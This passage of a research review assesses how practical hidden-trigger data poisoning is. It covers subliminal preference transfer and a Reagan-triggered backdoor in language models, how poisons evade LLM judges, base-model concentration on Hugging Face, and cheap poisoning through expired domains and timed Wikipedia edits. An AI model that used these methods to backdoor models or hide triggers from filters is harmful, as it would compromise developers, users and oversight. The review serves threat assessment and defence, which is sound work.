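| Subject | GPT-4.1, baseline | GPT-4.1, informed judge | GPT-4.1, paraphrased | GPT-4.1 Mini, baseline | GPT-4.1 Mini, informed judge | GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrased |
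|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

Models trained on clean data scored near zero, so the teacher and student did not need to share weights. On GPT-4.1 Mini, paraphrasing cut the success rate by more than half for three of the four subjects but raised it for the fourth. Draganov and colleagues describe even the strongest defences as having only a marginal effect, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. The informed judge flagged at most 5.8% of the examples and made less difference than paraphrasing.

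Results varied widely across other student models. Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Catholicism 12%, while Gemma 4 named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%, so an attacker could not easily predict which subjects would work on which model.

Draganov and colleagues also made a version with a trigger. In half of the training examples, a model that favoured Reagan wrote the requests and one that favoured Catholicism wrote the answers, with visible references to both subjects removed. The other half was clean data. All four student models then named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan than when it did not.

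Of the language-model experiments covered here, this experiment comes closest to a clean-label, hidden-trigger backdoor that works without shared weights. The trigger was not very precise, because mentioning the United States also raised the rate, though by less than mentioning Reagan did. The reverse version, in which Catholicism was meant to trigger a preference for Reagan, worked much worse.

### Clean data dilutes the effect

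The main datasets consisted entirely of text from the biased teacher, a much larger poison budget than most attacks use. Draganov and colleagues found that the poisoned share mattered more than the number of poisons. A preference transferred about as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. Feng and colleagues tested a larger Gemma model and also found that adding clean answers weakened the effect, which disappeared when the poisoned share was small.

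This is the opposite of the near-constant poison count that Souly and colleagues found for visible triggers. The difference is probably because training on clean text has little effect on how a model responds to a rare trigger phrase, whereas clean answers to everyday requests train it to respond without the teacher's bias, which directly counteracts a general preference. Draganov and colleagues tested different shares only for preferences, so an attack with a trigger might be harder to dilute.

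The effect was also stronger with open-ended requests. With 5,000 poisoned answers to such requests, the student named the subject more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for requests that left the teacher less freedom. The teacher has many chances to express a preference in a story but very few in an answer to an arithmetic question.

### Does the prose still carry meaning?

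The filtered prose may still contain associations with its subject. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier blog post about the same method, concedes that the method "isn't strictly subliminal" for this reason. The pro-Stalin answers often used the phrase "forging ahead", for example, and the pro-New York answers recommended public transport as a solution to climate change. Some students also came to prefer Lenin to Stalin, or Eastern Orthodoxy to Catholicism, which suggests that they had learned a general theme rather than the exact subject.

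In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, Conmy (2026) questions whether the filters caught associations such as London with rain or fish and chips. One answer in the pro-UK data that passed the first filters was "bin liners", a British term for rubbish bags. The informed judge later removed that answer, but removing such examples did not stop the transfer.

Feng and colleagues tested the objection on the Catholicism data. They listed words that suggest the subject without naming it, such as "grace" and "reverence", and found that about 1 in 200 examples contained such a word. A newer language model, given the original judge's instructions, rejected about half of a sample of these examples and 2% of a sample of the others. They then had the same teacher write new data and used the newer model to filter it. Students trained on this stricter set named Catholicism at most about half as often.

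Leaked meaning therefore seems to explain a substantial part of the effect, although this test had only one run for each setting. The rest could come from associations too subtle for the newer judge to detect, or from patterns unrelated to meaning. Feng and colleagues report that, in follow-up work by others, people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data.

The distinction affects which defence could work. If the prose carries its influence through meaning, a model from any family can absorb it, but a careful reader or a better filter might detect it. A reader can't detect the influence in number lists, but it transfers strongly only when teacher and student share their weights, so a developer can reduce that risk by using a teacher from a different model family.

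Checks on the finished model are less reliable for backdoors than for plain preferences. Draganov and colleagues asked models directly about their favourite things and used a language model to judge the answers. The judge flagged every evaluation of the students with a plain pro-Reagan preference as suspicious, but it also flagged 30% of the evaluations of a clean model. The same questions worked much less well on students with the Reagan trigger.

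## How often real fine-tuning meets the conditions

Researchers can arrange all the conditions an attack needs in an experiment. A real attacker has to guess which model the developer will fine-tune, get enough poisoned examples into the training data, rely on the training to preserve their effect, and later give the finished model an input containing the trigger. There is some evidence on each of these conditions, though most of it comes from studies of other questions.

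### Guessing the base model

The best data come from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, whose records often name the model a developer started from. Lambert and Brand (2026) used these records in *The ATOM Report* to count new fine-tunes and adapters of about 1,500 leading language models, ignoring any with five downloads or fewer. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of them in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama family peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. The 69% may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, but Qwen's share had been about 40% or more since May 2025.

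Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* also describes fine-tunes concentrating on the base models of five organisations during 2025. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that put the number of models derived from Qwen at 151,448 in 2026, 4.7 times the number derived from Llama. Fortune (2026) quotes the same report's description of Qwen as "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing a model to fine-tune.

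A family is not a set of weights, however. The chance of preparing poisons on the right weights is

$$P(\text{right weights})=P(\text{right family})\times P(\text{right weights}\mid\text{right family})$$

Qwen3 alone has 66 models. If Qwen's 69% share of new fine-tunes were spread evenly over them, each would be the base for about 1% of new fine-tunes. The real spread is far from even. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all the models of six competing organisations. If one of these small models were the base for a fifth of Qwen fine-tunes (an invented figure), it would be the base for about 14% of all new fine-tunes. Lambert and Brand do not give shares for individual base models, so the true figure could be between 1% and 14%, or outside that range.

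The broadest count has the same limitation. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traces 90.1% of 109,211 models to 161 root models. An average root accounts for only about 0.6% of the total, so the models are less concentrated than the small number of roots suggests. The sample also starts from models that applications on Hugging Face use, so it probably overrepresents popular families.

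Many descendants of a base model are not built directly from its weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of models on Hugging Face. In one example, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives, of which only 18 came directly from IBM's model and 128 came from another derivative. Poisons made for IBM's weights would have been applied, in those 128 cases, to weights that had already changed. This tree is unusually deep, since most chains in the larger count end after one or two generations.

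The evidence on hidden triggers is strongest for image classifiers, but there is much less data on their base models. Goldblum and colleagues give no shares for the few standard networks that most transfer learning starts from. CLIP ViT-Large, a popular image encoder, appeared in 60 of the 3,859 applications in the supply-chain count, or about 1.6%. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face and found that no model of any kind accounted for more than 2.9%. Concentration had fallen for several years before rising again in 2025.

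These odds all apply to an attacker who guesses blindly. An attacker targeting a particular developer may not have to guess, because many developers name their base model when they publish, and a developer may well use the same model again. But none of these counts includes models that companies fine-tune and keep private.

### Getting enough poisons into the data

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 48.1% fine-tuned models from third parties, and 24.3% used no third-party models. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, and the data were public in 6.6%.

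Training data closed to outsiders can still contain public material. Among respondents with closed data, 47.1% used no public data, but 17.4% took more than half of their data from public sources. Across the whole sample, 30.3% used no public data, 20.7% did not answer, and about half used at least some. Developers also collect data from their own users. Schwarzschild and colleagues point to training sets made from received emails and uploaded files, often with nothing to stop a malicious contributor.

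An attacker who can contribute to a dataset must still contribute enough examples for the poisoning to work. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many of the first 100 results for each came from the same source. The largest source supplied between 5 pictures, for "frog", and 14, for "dog", with an average of about 8. The five largest sources together supplied between 20 and 36.

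In their main test, Saha and colleagues needed to poison one in nine pictures of the target class, and Dao and colleagues poisoned one in ten. Dogs were the only class for which a single source supplied either share of the pictures. Sleeper Agent worked about half the time with 2% of a class poisoned, but against networks trained from scratch. The count therefore suggests that one existing website would rarely supply enough pictures for the attacks on fine-tuned classifiers. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who posts pictures on many sites, or about a developer who needs several hundred pictures of something obscure.

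The size of these demands is easy to miss when a paper gives the budget as a share of the whole dataset. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 classes with $n$ pictures each, and the attacker alters 10% of one class. The altered share of the data is

$$\frac{0.10\times n}{1000\times n}=0.0001=0.01\%$$

In a dataset roughly the size of ImageNet, with 1,300 pictures per class, 10% of one class is 130 pictures out of 1.3 million. In a ten-class dataset, 10% of one class would be 1% of all the pictures, and in a two-class dataset it would be 5%.

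Grosse and colleagues compared the answers they collected with 32 papers on backdoors and concluded that researchers are too generous to the attacker. In 20 of the papers, the attack altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, more than most companies would expose. Most clean-label attacks alter a much smaller share of the dataset, but their researchers are generous in how much of a single class they let the attacker alter. In a balanced set of 1,000 classes, an attacker who altered every picture in one class would have altered only 0.1% of the data.

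*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence that outsiders can alter popular datasets. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures again. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two such datasets, LAION-400M (about 40,000 pictures) or COYO-700M.

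To measure whether anyone would have downloaded poisoned pictures, researchers bought several expired domains that had hosted pictures for each dataset. They served no pictures and logged the requests. By a cautious count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

This 0.01% matches the percentage in the worked example, but the attacker's access is different. The buyer can replace only the pictures that the expired domains hosted, which are scattered over many subjects, and cannot change the captions. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose subjects to suit the domains on sale. They replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it from scratch, which misclassified one chosen picture 60% of the time. The attack did not use a trigger or involve fine-tuning.

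Small labelled datasets, which are closer to what developers use for fine-tuning, were more exposed because they are older. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought at least 0.61%, or about 600, of the roughly 100,000 celebrity photographs in FaceScrub. Dao and colleagues needed only 26 to 30 poisoned photographs for their face-recognition attacks, but all of them had to be in one person's class, and the 600 would be spread over many people.

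Text datasets have a different weakness. Wikipedia's editors undo most vandalism quickly, but developers download snapshots taken on a predictable schedule. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a snapshot could have captured well-timed malicious edits to 6.5% of English articles before anyone reversed them, ignoring defenses such as blocking the attacker's account. Several datasets for specific tasks, including question answering, draw on Wikipedia. But a usable text poison must also resemble encyclopedia content, and they did not test whether one could.

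After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added cryptographic hashes, which let a downloader check that a picture has not changed. But the check also rejects harmless changes. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the original pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the rest failed because websites had resized or re-encoded them. A developer who enforced the check would throw away more than 60% of the surviving data.

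### Whether the developer's training preserves the effect

There is little evidence on how developers train, and even less on the choices that matter here. Longpre and colleagues found that models made with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes low-rank adapters, accounted for 8.8% of downloads in 2025, up from 0.7% in 2022 and earlier. Downloads measure how popular the finished models are, not how many developers use the method. The study also doesn't measure how many developers freeze a feature extractor, how long they fine-tune, or how far the weights move.

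An attacker should also expect data augmentation, which Schwarzschild and colleagues call standard practice and which can weaken a hidden-trigger attack.

The data may not suit the attack. More than half of Grosse and colleagues' respondents worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 numbers. Even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so a spreadsheet row with 50 entries offers much less room for hidden changes. Experiments on hidden triggers rarely use this kind of data, so their success rates cannot be applied to it.

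The models people download have also changed, and the published tests cover a shrinking share of them. Convolutional networks, the models attacked in most of the image experiments, made up 8.8% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' 2025 figures, while models that generate text made up 20.3%.

### Presenting the trigger

In Grosse and colleagues' survey, outsiders could submit inputs to 39.5% of the models, and so could present a trigger, but had no such access to 48.1%. Many of the models they could access accepted fewer than 100 queries, which would hinder attacks that learn by trial and error, but a working backdoor may need only one query.

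Outsiders could reach both the training data and the model's inputs for 4.7% of all respondents. Among respondents with public training data, the share was about 70%, so an attacker who could reach the data could usually reach the model too. The 70% is only a rough guide because it represents roughly 13 out of 18 people.

A trigger can also reach a model when the attacker has no formal access to it. A person can put a trigger sticker on a stop sign without permission to query anyone's software, and ordinary users will type a film title without knowing that it is a trigger. Language models that act as agents read web pages and files written by strangers, so an attacker could place a text trigger there.

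Triggerless attacks are less reliable than backdoors when the target image varies. When Schwarzschild and colleagues made poisons for one picture and tested the model on its mirror image, feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and convex polytope's from 88% to 40%. An attacker who cannot control the exact photograph a camera takes therefore has good reason to prefer a backdoor, although a trigger large enough to work reliably may also be large enough to notice.

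### Common practices compared

The table applies the four conditions to six ways of training a model. "Known" means someone has measured the point directly, at least in a laboratory. "Inferred" means it follows from a related measurement, and "unknown" means the studies covered here give no good basis for a judgement. The third condition applies only to hidden triggers.

| Practice | Attacker can guess the base model | Enough poisons get in | Training preserves the effect | Attacker can present the trigger |
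|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, new final layer | Inferred: developers reuse a few public networks | Inferred: one source rarely supplies a tenth of a class | Known: it can with shared weights, but success ranges from 3% to 100% | Inferred: an object in view of a camera |
| End-to-end fine-tuning of open weights | Inferred: family shares are known, but not shares of exact weights | Inferred for scraped pictures, as above | Known: gradient matching can work, while the original hidden-trigger attack nearly always fails | Inferred: an object or a phrase |
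| Low-rank adapters | Inferred, as for open weights | Unknown | Unknown for poisons that an attacker has altered | Inferred: usually a phrase |
| Hosted fine-tuning services | Inferred: the model's name is public, but its weights may be secret | Unknown | Known for one imprecise trigger on OpenAI models | Inferred: usually a phrase |
| Training on another model's outputs | Inferred: the same family shares apply | Unknown: records seldom say where a dataset came from | Known: a weakened backdoor can pass between copies of one model | Inferred: only if the attacker knows what the trigger is |
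| Training from scratch | Known: there is no base model to guess | Inferred: control of 0.01% of some datasets is cheap, but scattered | Known: 41% to 85% when the attacker knows the architecture | Inferred: an object in view of a camera |

Every entry in the last column is "inferred" because Grosse and colleagues did not break down access by training method. The answer depends mainly on what the finished product does.

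The "unknown" cells fall in the three rows that matter most for language models. There is a count of how many scraped pictures come from one source, but no equivalent for the instructions and answers that developers use to fine-tune language models. The origins of those datasets are also hard to trace. Of the 2,406 datasets in the supply-chain study, only 68 had any recorded link to another dataset. A developer could be training on text from a backdoored model and have no way to find out.

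Everyone who fine-tunes a given model through a hosted service starts from the same weights, which is ideal for poisons made to fit those weights. But if the provider keeps the weights secret, an attacker would have to make the poisons using a surrogate model, which usually works much less well when the architecture is unfamiliar. An attacker who instead posts the outputs of another fine-tuned copy of the same model would not need to see the weights.

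### Reported incidents

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison a dataset. They searched for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, they found one, which its new owner used to show advertisements. In LAION-400M they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and found nothing that looked malicious. Their data end in 2022 and 2023.

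Grosse and colleagues write that an earlier survey of practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), recorded cases of poisoning at companies. They mention these cases only briefly and do not say how the attackers made the poisons, so the cases could be anything from spam to a planned backdoor.

TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who openly poison data and hope to make those systems useless. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to work normally except when its input contains the trigger.

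*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's research on AI agents that write software, explains how poisoned datasets and tampered model files can lead such agents to run an attacker's code. That would be more serious than misreading a picture, and it gives attackers a clearer motive than most of the image experiments do.

None of these accounts documents a real attack that combined correct labels with a hidden trigger, but that is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. The supply-chain study collected 18 dataset problems reported by users, all of which were easy to notice, such as files that would not load or labels that were wrong. A successful clean-label backdoor would not give users a problem like that to report, and even a misread stop sign could pass for an ordinary error.

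An attacker would also need a reason to choose this method. Visible triggers and false labels require fewer poisoned examples and less knowledge of the victim, and they work well enough if nobody checks the data. Hidden triggers help only against a developer who checks the data carefully but still trains on material from strangers.

### What practitioners fear and what officials advise

Industry worries about poisoning more than the record of incidents would suggest. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 organisations that feared it more than any other attack on machine learning. But of the 325 model problems that users reported in the supply-chain study, only three concerned adversarial attacks, while most concerned general security, made-up answers or privacy. These findings are compatible, because users report the problems they notice, while organisations may also fear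 attacks they would miss.

News coverage such as Anand's (2026) *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* may add to the worry by warning businesses that fewer than 300 poisoned files can mislead a language model. That number is consistent with Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, but those had a visible trigger, so it should not be used to estimate how many files a hidden-trigger attack needs.

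The main official reference in the United States is the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST describes it as voluntary guidance for identifying and managing attacks on machine learning, including poisoning, and as a step towards standard terms. Its definition of backdoor poisoning assumes that the poisoned examples contain the trigger. A company that used the definition as a checklist might therefore search its data only for a repeated pattern, and that search would miss a hidden-trigger attack.

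The EU's AI Act goes further because it is law. Grosse and colleagues note that Article 15 lists poisoning among the threats that developers may have to address, but only "where appropriate". They think the qualification is justified because access to data and models varies widely between systems. This wording also leaves each developer to decide whether an attack that nobody has documented in practice is worth defending against.

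### Two readings of the evidence

The threat could be small because an attack needs several conditions to hold at once. Among Grosse and colleagues' respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and 4.7% had open data and open inputs. If fine-tuning were unrelated to openness, roughly 2% of respondents would both fine-tune a third-party model and give an outsider the access a backdoor needs. The attacker would still have to know the right weights and supply perhaps a tenth of one class, and the poisoning would have to survive training.

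The share is larger if we assume that any public data in the training set gives an attacker a way to poison it. About half of respondents used some public data, 39.5% accepted outside inputs, and 48.1% fine-tuned. If the three were unrelated, about 9% of respondents would meet all of them. Neither this figure nor the smaller one estimates how many models an attacker could backdoor, because both leave out the base model and the attack's success rate. Both figures also date from 2023, before much of the recent growth in fine-tuning.

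The opposing argument is that developers rely on so few base models that an attacker has a reasonable chance of guessing the right one. An attacker who does not care which developer is affected can prepare poisons for one popular model and post them. Developers published about 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to the report quoted by Constellation Research. Even if only 1% of them started from the weights the attacker chose, that would be about two a day, or some 400 over the seven months. Poisons made on several models at once could cover more derivatives.

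But those developers would also have to collect the attacker's data for a task that includes the classes the attack depends on. Poisons that make stop signs look like speed-limit signs are useless against someone building a customer-service assistant. There are therefore far fewer possible victims than the base model's popularity suggests, unless the poisons are in a general-purpose dataset that many developers use.

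The concentration is best documented for language models, while the attacks that depend most clearly on shared weights target image classifiers. The attacks that have worked best on language models use visible triggers, which work regardless of the starting weights, so a shared base model gives those attackers little help. A shared base would help most with backdoors that pass through another model's outputs, but none of these studies measures how often developers train on text from an unknown source.
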